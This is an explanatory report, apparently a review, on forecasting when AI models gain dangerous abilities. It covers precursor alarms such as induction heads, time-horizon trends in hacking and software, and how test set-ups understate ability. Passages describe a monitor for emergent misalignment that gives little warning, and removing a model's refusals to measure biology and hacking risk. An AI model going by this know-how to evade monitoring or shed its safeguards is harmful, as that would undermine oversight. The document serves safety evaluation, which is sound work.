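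One-layer models never formed induction heads, because the mechanism needs one head to pass information to another. A design change that let a single layer combine information from neighbouring tokens gave one-layer models the ability and led deeper models to acquire it sooner. Deleting the induction heads from small models greatly reduced their use of earlier text, but for large models the evidence is mainly correlational.

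The timing depends partly on the training set-up. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Such a formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so a developer needs a signal from the run itself to predict an individual run. The previous-token head is an obvious candidate.

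### Scoring an alarm as a forecast

An alarm that went off at the first step of every run would never miss an ability, but it would be useless. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, therefore judged precursors by their false-alarm rate as well as their lead time. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs that set off the alarm among those in which the ability never appears. Lead time is

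$$\text{lead} = t_{\text{emergence}} - t_{\text{alarm}}$$

This is different from warning time, which runs from detection until outsiders gain access.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages. The runs differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The alarm went off when a score for attention to the previous token reached 0.10. Howe counted the ability as present once the model predicted repeated text much better than new text in two consecutive tests, which happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe compared this alarm with one based on the training loss, using the loss threshold that worked best in hindsight.

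| Alarm based on | Rank correlation with time of emergence | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Training loss | 0.977 | 50 steps |

The abilities emerged in almost the same order as both alarms, with rank correlations very close to 1. However, the loss alarm mostly detected the jump as it was happening, and in one case 25 steps too late. The previous-token head alarm came before the ability by about 15% of the training needed to reach it. The models' early, partial improvement at copying was almost uncorrelated with when the ability emerged (−0.03).

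Howe then tested the rule on new runs without adjusting it. The rule predicted that the ability would emerge 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, an interval Howe had designed to cover 90% of runs. The prediction was right for 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and for 9 of 10 runs in a different artificial language.

### Negative runs and the trap language

To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 models in which the ability could not appear. Ten were trained on the same language without repeated passages, so copying would not improve their predictions, and five had only one layer. None of the 15 set off the alarm.

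This success depended partly on the language. Its next token depended only on the current one, so attention to the previous token was useful only for copying repeated passages. Howe therefore built a "trap" language in which the previous token also helped to predict the next one, which made previous-token heads useful even to models that could not learn to copy. In 10 runs where Howe had blocked the copying ability, the alarm went off falsely every time.

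The fix was to raise an alarm only when the previous-token head and a partial improvement in copying appeared in the same test. Neither sign was reliable alone, but together they gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 unblocked runs, the combined alarms came in the same order as the abilities, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

The trap shows why a developer needs negative runs that closely resemble runs in which the dangerous ability develops. A component of a dangerous ability may also have harmless uses. For instance, a model could learn to read program code closely to repair it, and an alarm based on that skill would go off for every competent coding model. Across all the experiments, Howe's final rules gave no false alarms in 33 negative runs. Even if those runs were a fair sample, that result would be consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

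### The 1.19 rule

Howe next tried to find out why the lead was about 975 steps, and found that the number was not fixed. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, made the gap between alarm and emergence 2.27 times as long. Halving the number of examples per update made it 2.35 times as long. Across 80 runs, though, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to emergence, with a median of 0.843. Turned around, this gives a forecast:

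$$t_{\text{emergence}} \approx \frac{t_{\text{alarm}}}{0.843} \approx 1.19\, t_{\text{alarm}}$$

If the alarm goes off at step 10,000, the ability should emerge at about step 11,900. Howe also set a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, or 11,100 to 13,600 in this example. In a blind test at a new learning rate, the ability emerged within the range in all five runs.

If the rule held for a large model and the ability emerged on day 60 of training, the alarm would come around day 50, with a range of day 44 to day 54. About ten days' notice would be useful, because the Frontier Model Forum estimates that a close examination of a worrying model takes about that long. But nobody has tested the rule on a large model, and Howe has no confirmed explanation for the fraction.

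### How well other precursors work

Most of the evidence for precursors is weaker than this. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all of it is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, choose a measure that tracks it, and apply that measure to old checkpoints. Barez and colleagues also cite cases outside grokking in which internal structures formed before a model improved at grammar or at recalling facts. These cases show that internal changes can precede an ability. To forecast one, researchers would have to predict when it will appear before it does, and count the false alarms.

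In an earlier set of grokking experiments, Howe tried a signal that required no knowledge of the task. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a test whose criteria Howe had fixed beforehand. It gave false alarms, and it had largely been detecting Howe's own changes to the training method. Another monitor, tuned to avoid false alarms, worked well until the training method changed, which would matter in practice because developers change their methods often. *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a different measure that is calculated from the network's internal states and needs no task labels, and reports that it reacts many epochs before ordinary performance measures. Such a measure would be valuable for detecting abilities that nobody has named, but Howe's results are a reason to ask for its false-alarm rate before relying on it.

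*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) tracked how many independent dimensions a network uses to represent a task. The number falls early in training, then recovers before the network gets better at hard tasks. In a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the change came about 49,000 steps before the model learned a logical-deduction task. There was no detectable gap on easy tasks. In Billa's small models, the number fell within roughly the first 1,000 steps for every task, so the fall would precede any ability that takes much longer to learn and is little help in predicting when the model will learn it.

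Some monitors often give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested an alarm for bad behaviour that spreads beyond the examples a model was fine-tuned on. The false-positive rate was only 2.0%, but the median lead time was zero steps. Among the 24 runs that both set off the alarm and crossed the danger line, the alarm came early in four, on time in 16 and late in four.

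There may also be a limit to how early any precursor can appear. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically how a one-layer network learns to copy the previous token, which is the first half of the induction mechanism. With the standard form of attention, the favoured solution switches abruptly once there is enough training data, while with a simplified, linear form, the copying pattern develops gradually. The theory describes the effect of adding data, which is not quite the same as following one run through time, but it suggests that Howe's precursor may itself arrive suddenly, with no earlier signal to watch for.

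### Abilities that arrive at random times

Howe's runs differed in timing by about 30% despite identical settings. The variation can be larger in ordinary language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. In one test, the model had to complete a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it sooner on average, though models of the same size learned it at very different training steps. Different examples of the same task could also become solvable at different times.

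The researchers then asked what a model lacks just before the jump. They took the first checkpoint that solved the task and recorded its attention patterns, meaning how much weight each head gave to each earlier token. They then inserted the patterns from 16 heads into the preceding checkpoint. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that this closed most of the performance gap between the two checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint could already do much of the processing the task required, but its heads were attending to the wrong tokens.

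A failed test therefore does not show that a checkpoint is far from having an ability. Similarly, Billa found that a simple classifier trained on a network's internal states could extract the right answer before the network could produce it. An outsider could not repeat the patching experiment without the later checkpoint, but might get the same effect from fine-tuning, which Snell and colleagues used to make abilities appear earlier.

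Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied what this randomness does to comparisons between model sizes. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one of successes and one of failures. The average score is then

$$\bar{s} = q\,s_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,s_{\text{failure}}$$

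where $q$ is the share of runs that succeed and the two values of $s$ are the average scores in each cluster. As the models grew, $q$ mostly rose gradually, even though an individual series of models could jump from one cluster to the other. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them.

Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one model size and 90% at the next. A developer that trains one model at each size has a 63% chance (0.7 × 0.9) of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed. This would look like a threshold between the two sizes, even though 30% of runs at the smaller size produce the ability. Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size for the addition task, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

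The researchers found the same clustering in a language model with 500 million parameters. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset its final attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds and trained it further on news text mixed with exam questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored near zero on the exam because they had not learned the answer format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level consistently. Part of an apparent gain in knowledge on such a test can come from a model learning a simple skill, such as the answer format, that it needs to show what it knows.

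A developer that can afford only one full-scale run sees only one of the possible results. If that model lacks an ability, another run with the same data and settings might still produce a model that has it.

### Testing successive checkpoints

Developers cannot yet apply Howe's method to the abilities that worry them most. The models in the blind tests had two layers, the ability was named in advance, and earlier research had identified its precursor. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for breaking into a corporate network, which combines many skills. A company also cannot train 30 copies of its largest model to calibrate an alarm. Howe suggests building negative runs by removing the training data that an ability needs. This is possible in principle at any scale, but the developer must know which data to remove.

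In practice, developers test successive checkpoints of the model itself. They need a test for the ability, but they can use it without understanding the internal mechanism. Testing usually detects an ability after it has formed, so the lead time is zero or negative. The warning time can still be positive, because outsiders normally gain access only after release.

Barez and colleagues caution that tests on intermediate checkpoints offer only limited assurance about the final model if an ability can appear after a little more training. The final model may be stronger than the version testers examined, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Testing more often reduces this problem but does not remove it.

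A score aimed at one ability, such as the comparison between the 50th and 500th tokens, can reveal a change that the overall loss hides. For abilities that nobody has named, Barez and colleagues describe a method that groups training examples whose losses fall at the same time. These groups can point to a concept that the model learned abruptly, but someone still has to work out what the concept is and whether it matters.

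Finding a change is useful only if the developer acts on it. Barez and colleagues describe a procedure in which the developer decides beforehand what result would be unacceptable, tests for it at each checkpoint, and changes the data or returns to an earlier checkpoint if it occurs. The developer then tests again, because the ability may come back as training continues. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale.

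## Trend lines across successive models

A developer can also predict its next model's capabilities from the models that it and its competitors have already finished. If successive models have improved at a steady rate, the developer can extend the trend and prepare for the next model before training it. This requires only test scores, release dates and a scale for comparing models that may be years apart, not knowledge of a model's loss or internal mechanisms.

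### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
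2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results, giving the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve passes through 50% or 80%.

The curve can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. For example, if $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is one hour, and the model still completes one in five 16-hour tasks. An attacker who can try repeatedly may care more about that last figure than about either horizon.

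The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can work unattended, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that models do worse on messier ones.

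In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's estimates, the leading models passed through this range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at about an hour. Some of the growth in that period may reflect the scale more than improvement in the models, but this can't explain rapid growth since then.

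### One scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks have no human times, and a new model rarely takes the same tests as one from two years earlier. Item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed to compare people who had sat different exams, offers a way round this. In its application to AI, each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, and the expected score is

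$$\text{Score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

The constant $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and constants that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models link them. For example, a 2025 model tested on both an old benchmark and a new one links 2023 models tested only on the old one to 2026 models tested only on the new one. The research group Epoch AI publishes a general index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic has its own version.

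The formula also shows that an index can only distinguish strong models if someone has written a test that is hard for them. With $\alpha_b = 1$, two models with abilities of 4 and 5 score 98.2% and 99.3% on a benchmark of difficulty 0, a gap that a few badly worded questions could hide. On a benchmark of difficulty 4, they score 50% and 73%.

### Doubling times for hacking and software

Researchers usually summarise the growth of time horizons by a doubling time $d$. After $t$ months, a horizon that began at $H_0$ has reached

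$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the hacking ability of successive AI models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025, then 4.7 months in February 2026 for the period since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or an isolated break.

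| Series | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, estimated November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| METR, software, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| AISI, hacking, estimated February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software, estimated November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

A developer that relied on AISI's first estimate would have planned for horizons to roughly triple in the following year. Three months later, AISI's figures implied that they would grow nearly sixfold in a year.

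AISI's series measures horizons at 80% success on tasks in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. Experts have been timed on only a little over a third of the tasks, and the other times are estimates. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. AISI also limits how much text a model may process per task, which keeps results comparable but understates what newer models can do. When AISI left out one model at a time, the estimated doubling time for the period before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it does not depend much on any single model.

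The last figure in the table comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's review of public models in November. The leading horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, the latter measured on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

These trends depend partly on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that enlarging the task collection from 170 tasks to 228 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The trend line became steeper because the estimates for the same models changed, with GPT-5's horizon rising by 55% and that of an early GPT-4 model falling by 57%.

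Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. METR may have hired better people for the harder tasks, which would affect the slope, but this has not been tested.

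Even with the right slope, a developer can misjudge when models will reach a given task length. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon shifts that date by about four months, which is longer than many gaps between releases.

A more basic objection is that the tasks don't represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. This is good evidence against reading a 27-hour horizon as three days of an employee's work. It is less reassuring about hacking, because exploits, like benchmark tasks, either work or fail, and the attacker can check. But real networks have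 defenders, and AISI says its results do not show how models would fare against them.

### Measuring a break in the trend

When a new model scores far above the line, the developer needs to know by how much. One test fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date, the breakpoint, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. With $t_b$ as the breakpoint, the fitted index is

$$C(t) = a + b_1 t + (b_2 - b_1)\max(t - t_b,\ 0), \qquad \text{slope ratio} = \frac{b_2}{b_1}$$

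A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress hasn't changed, and 2 means it has doubled. Anthropic applied this test to its own index in the system card for Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. All of them indicate a faster pace, but what used to be two years of progress would take about thirteen months at 1.86 and less than six at 4.3.

The range is wide because so few models lie beyond the break. Suppose a company releases a model every quarter, and its index goes 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 28. If the break comes at the fifth model, the later slope is 12 points a quarter and the ratio is 3. If it comes one model earlier, a line drawn from there to the last model rises by 8 points a quarter, and the ratio is 2. Both ratios depend on the last model's unexpectedly high score. It takes scores from later models to tell whether progress has become permanently faster or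 has jumped once and will now continue at the old rate.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that no measure of AI ability is known to have equal steps, as the degrees on a thermometer are. Data from more models would not solve this problem. Scores can rank models with some confidence without showing how much better one is than another, and a bend in a trend line could become straight on a different, equally defensible scale. The objection applies fully to claims such as "progress has doubled", but it matters less when the question is whether a model can now do a particular harmful task that earlier models could not.

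Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, draws a straight line through the leading models' scores since early 2025, and calculates when that line would have reached a new model's score. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Defenders relying on the trend would have expected a model like Mythos Preview in about November 2026.

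The benchmarks in this index mostly test whether a model can exploit a weakness already described to it. Epoch AI could not draw a trend for finding new weaknesses in source code, because models had nearly mastered every suitable test it knew of. It looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may be due as much to spending as to the models' skill. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched.

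Neither test could have given advance notice, because both need scores from a working version of the model, which by then already has the ability. Epoch AI published its estimate on June 11, two months after partners received the model, partly because some of the benchmarks that revealed the gap were new. A developer can run the same calculation privately before release, and the result may change its plans for that model. To predict the next model's abilities, the developer must again extrapolate from the scores of earlier models.

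A dot on the chart can also be out of date because it reflects an earlier checkpoint of the model. According to Epoch AI, the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks.

### When models pass the hardest tasks

The lower end of the uncertainty range for a model's ability may be enough to justify stronger safeguards, because it shows the least the model can do. To justify going without them, a developer needs an upper end that the model's ability almost certainly does not exceed. As models improve, developers become unable to estimate the upper end before the lower end.

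Testers find the upper limit from the tasks a model fails. If it fails most of the long tasks, the curve turns down and its position is clear, but if it passes nearly all of them, many curves fit equally well, including some that turn down only at task lengths far beyond the longest in the collection. The range around METR's estimates has widened in this way. The last row below is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the others are from *Time Horizon 1.1*.

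| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |

The results for Opus 4.6 were consistent with anything from less than a day's work to more than a week's. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its charts, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

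AISI ran into the same limit. Mythos Preview completed AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them, and the sixth once AISI lifted the cap on text. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The longest task in its collection takes 12 hours, so these results are very weak evidence of how a model would do on an intrusion that takes an expert a week.

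A saturated benchmark can hide differences between models as well as how capable the best one is. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview seemed equal partly because scores on several of the benchmarks first used to compare them were close to the maximum. The gap became clear on two newer tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in which models try to exploit real flaws in software such as browser components. The highest achievable score can also be below 100%. Epoch AI put it at 95% for one benchmark, because some questions were too vague, and at 65% for ExploitGym, because many of the software flaws in it probably can't be exploited in the required way.

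The remedy is to write harder tasks, but long tasks are expensive. Timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, not counting the cost of the tasks themselves. *Time Horizon 1.1* had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Even with more money, comparisons with people become less informative once the model is stronger, and Kinniment and colleagues report that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

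Cotra's article also shows that forecasts are hard to judge from such measurements. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a leading horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as a high guess. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the January forecast, though it comes from different tasks. Neither the March nor the November measurement is precise enough to show whether the forecast was good.

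### Whether past trends still set the pace

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Every model was scored on the same private text from OpenAI's own code, which avoids comparing losses on different data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A smooth scaling law gives no reason to expect such a bend unless something else changes, such as the training method or the growth of compute.

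The bend may have a one-off cause. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, and that its president described the model released near the bend as two years of research arriving at once. On this view, the company solved a problem, then applied the improvements it had accumulated and the computing power it already had. The loss would then fall steeply for a while before returning to a slower decline. The published data cover too few months since the bend to tell the two accounts apart.

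A faster fall in loss also does not necessarily mean an equally fast rise in ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning. Two general measures of ability, ECI and the similar MCI, show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. As a possible explanation, METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss does not capture, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

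Evidence of a lasting change is stronger at Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI's own contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of this.

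Others read the public part of the data differently. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's running page begun in 2024, notes that progress in OpenAI's models had a similar, roughly twofold speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's had none at the time. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together fits this explanation fairly well. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

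A single jump at Mythos Preview is harder to defend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that such a jump could explain the public models alone, but argues that it fails to explain the trend once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted the same points and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep matched them well. The data therefore support some increase in pace but do not establish its size.

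The explanation matters for forecasting because a catch-up ends, whereas help from AI could grow with each model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to help to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing time for experiments. If the two count equally and computing time grows no faster than before, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Cotra settles on about 10 times, because easy discoveries run out sooner at a higher pace. The calculation uses a very simple model of research, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, even a doubling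 time fitted to the past year could be too long for the next.

The acceleration may also be uneven. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of ability, all focused mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth measure showed no clear change, though it had too little early data to rule one out. Success at hacking is also easy to check, so the faster trends are a better guide to it than the older, slower ones. The evidence is much less useful for predicting progress in biology or persuasion.

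Companies can be slow to recognise a change of pace in their own work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR published that judgement on November 5, almost four months later.

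## How far tests understate what a model can do

The scores behind these trend lines depend on how the tests are set up, and testers usually get less out of a model than a determined user eventually could. A low score can come from weak prompts or tools, too little computation, a refusal, missing fine-tuning, or a fault in the test itself. Researchers estimate the elicitation gap by testing the same model with ordinary methods and then with better ones. The difference in scores is a minimum estimate of the gap, because someone may later find a method that works even better.

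### Prompts and tools

A language model only produces text. To carry out a task on a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands, returns the results and keeps track of the work. Changing the scaffold can more than double a model's measured performance. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculations on AI chips. The model made it 190 times faster with the standard tools and 427 times faster with experimental ones.

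A better scaffold can also let a model succeed at a task it otherwise always fails. In ExploitBench, models try to attack 41 already repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on this test. With the standard scaffold, Claude Mythos Preview took full control of the engine through 21 of the flaws, and no other model did so through any. One other model succeeded with 2 flaws, but only in a proprietary scaffold. Testers who used only the standard scaffold would have concluded that this model lacked the ability.

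Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put many such improvements on a single scale, the compute-equivalent gain. If $S$ is a benchmark score and $C$ is the model's training compute, the gain is the number $g$ for which

$$S_{\text{improved}}(C) = S_{\text{plain}}(gC)$$

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed prompting methods, tools, scaffolds, and ways of choosing among several answers or generating training data. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, an outsider might therefore spend less than $1 million on a gain that would otherwise take five times the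 training compute.

The survey included no new experiments, and its multiples do not carry over to current models because developers have since built some of the improvements, such as using a web browser, into the models' training. More recent studies measure the gap as a difference in test scores by rerunning a test under different conditions.

### The computation allowed per attempt

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may read and write in total during one attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI, raised this limit for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary so that the model could continue. The model could also submit new answers until it ran out of tokens or began repeating itself.

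| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
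| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual limits were already high. On HealthBench, raising the limit more than 600-fold made almost no difference. This may be because the questions depend mostly on what the model already knows, though McFadyen and colleagues caution that another scaffold or grading method might have given a different result.

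A tester also needs to know whether scores were still rising when the tokens ran out. McFadyen and colleagues estimated this by comparing the score $y$ at the limit with the score at half the limit:

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

The result is the number of points that a tenfold larger budget would add if the rise continued at the same rate. For example, if a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, the result is about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treated any result below 1 point as levelling off. On 71 hacking challenges, none of the ten models had levelled off at 50 million tokens.

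Longer attacks need even more tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulated attacks on company networks, and expects scores would keep rising beyond that. In the more detailed analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens on a 32-step attack. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

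The tests behind AISI's doubling times allow only 2.5 million tokens, one-fortieth as many. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so the low limit understates their ability more than it does that of older models. The true doubling times may therefore be shorter than the published ones.

Besides more tokens, a model benefits from feedback on whether its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers raised scores by 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points without it. Attackers often have such feedback, so a test that accepts only one answer gives a poor estimate of what they could achieve.

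The best way to use a fixed number of tokens also depends on the task, so a developer looking for a model's best performance has to try both one long attempt and several shorter ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models solved 41.7% of the questions in one long attempt. When the researchers divided the same number of tokens among ten shorter attempts and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, the figure rose to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with shorter attempts.

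Extra spending on running AI agents may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) takes completed runs by security agents and calculates how they would have scored with a lower spending limit. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive work, more spending and tool use brought no meaningful improvement. One defensive test cannot establish a general rule, but the result is a reason to measure attack and defense separately.

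### Refusals and faulty tests

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that OpenAI ran on its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in 2025. The ordinary version scored 0 on long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained the model to comply and gave it further practice in biology, it scored above the experts' level of roughly 20%. The model had never refused on the hacking tests, so removing its refusals made no difference to those results.

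Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview, without safeguards, for some of its analyses of severe risks so that refusals would not lower the scores. A developer that reports a low score on a dangerous task should say which version it tested.

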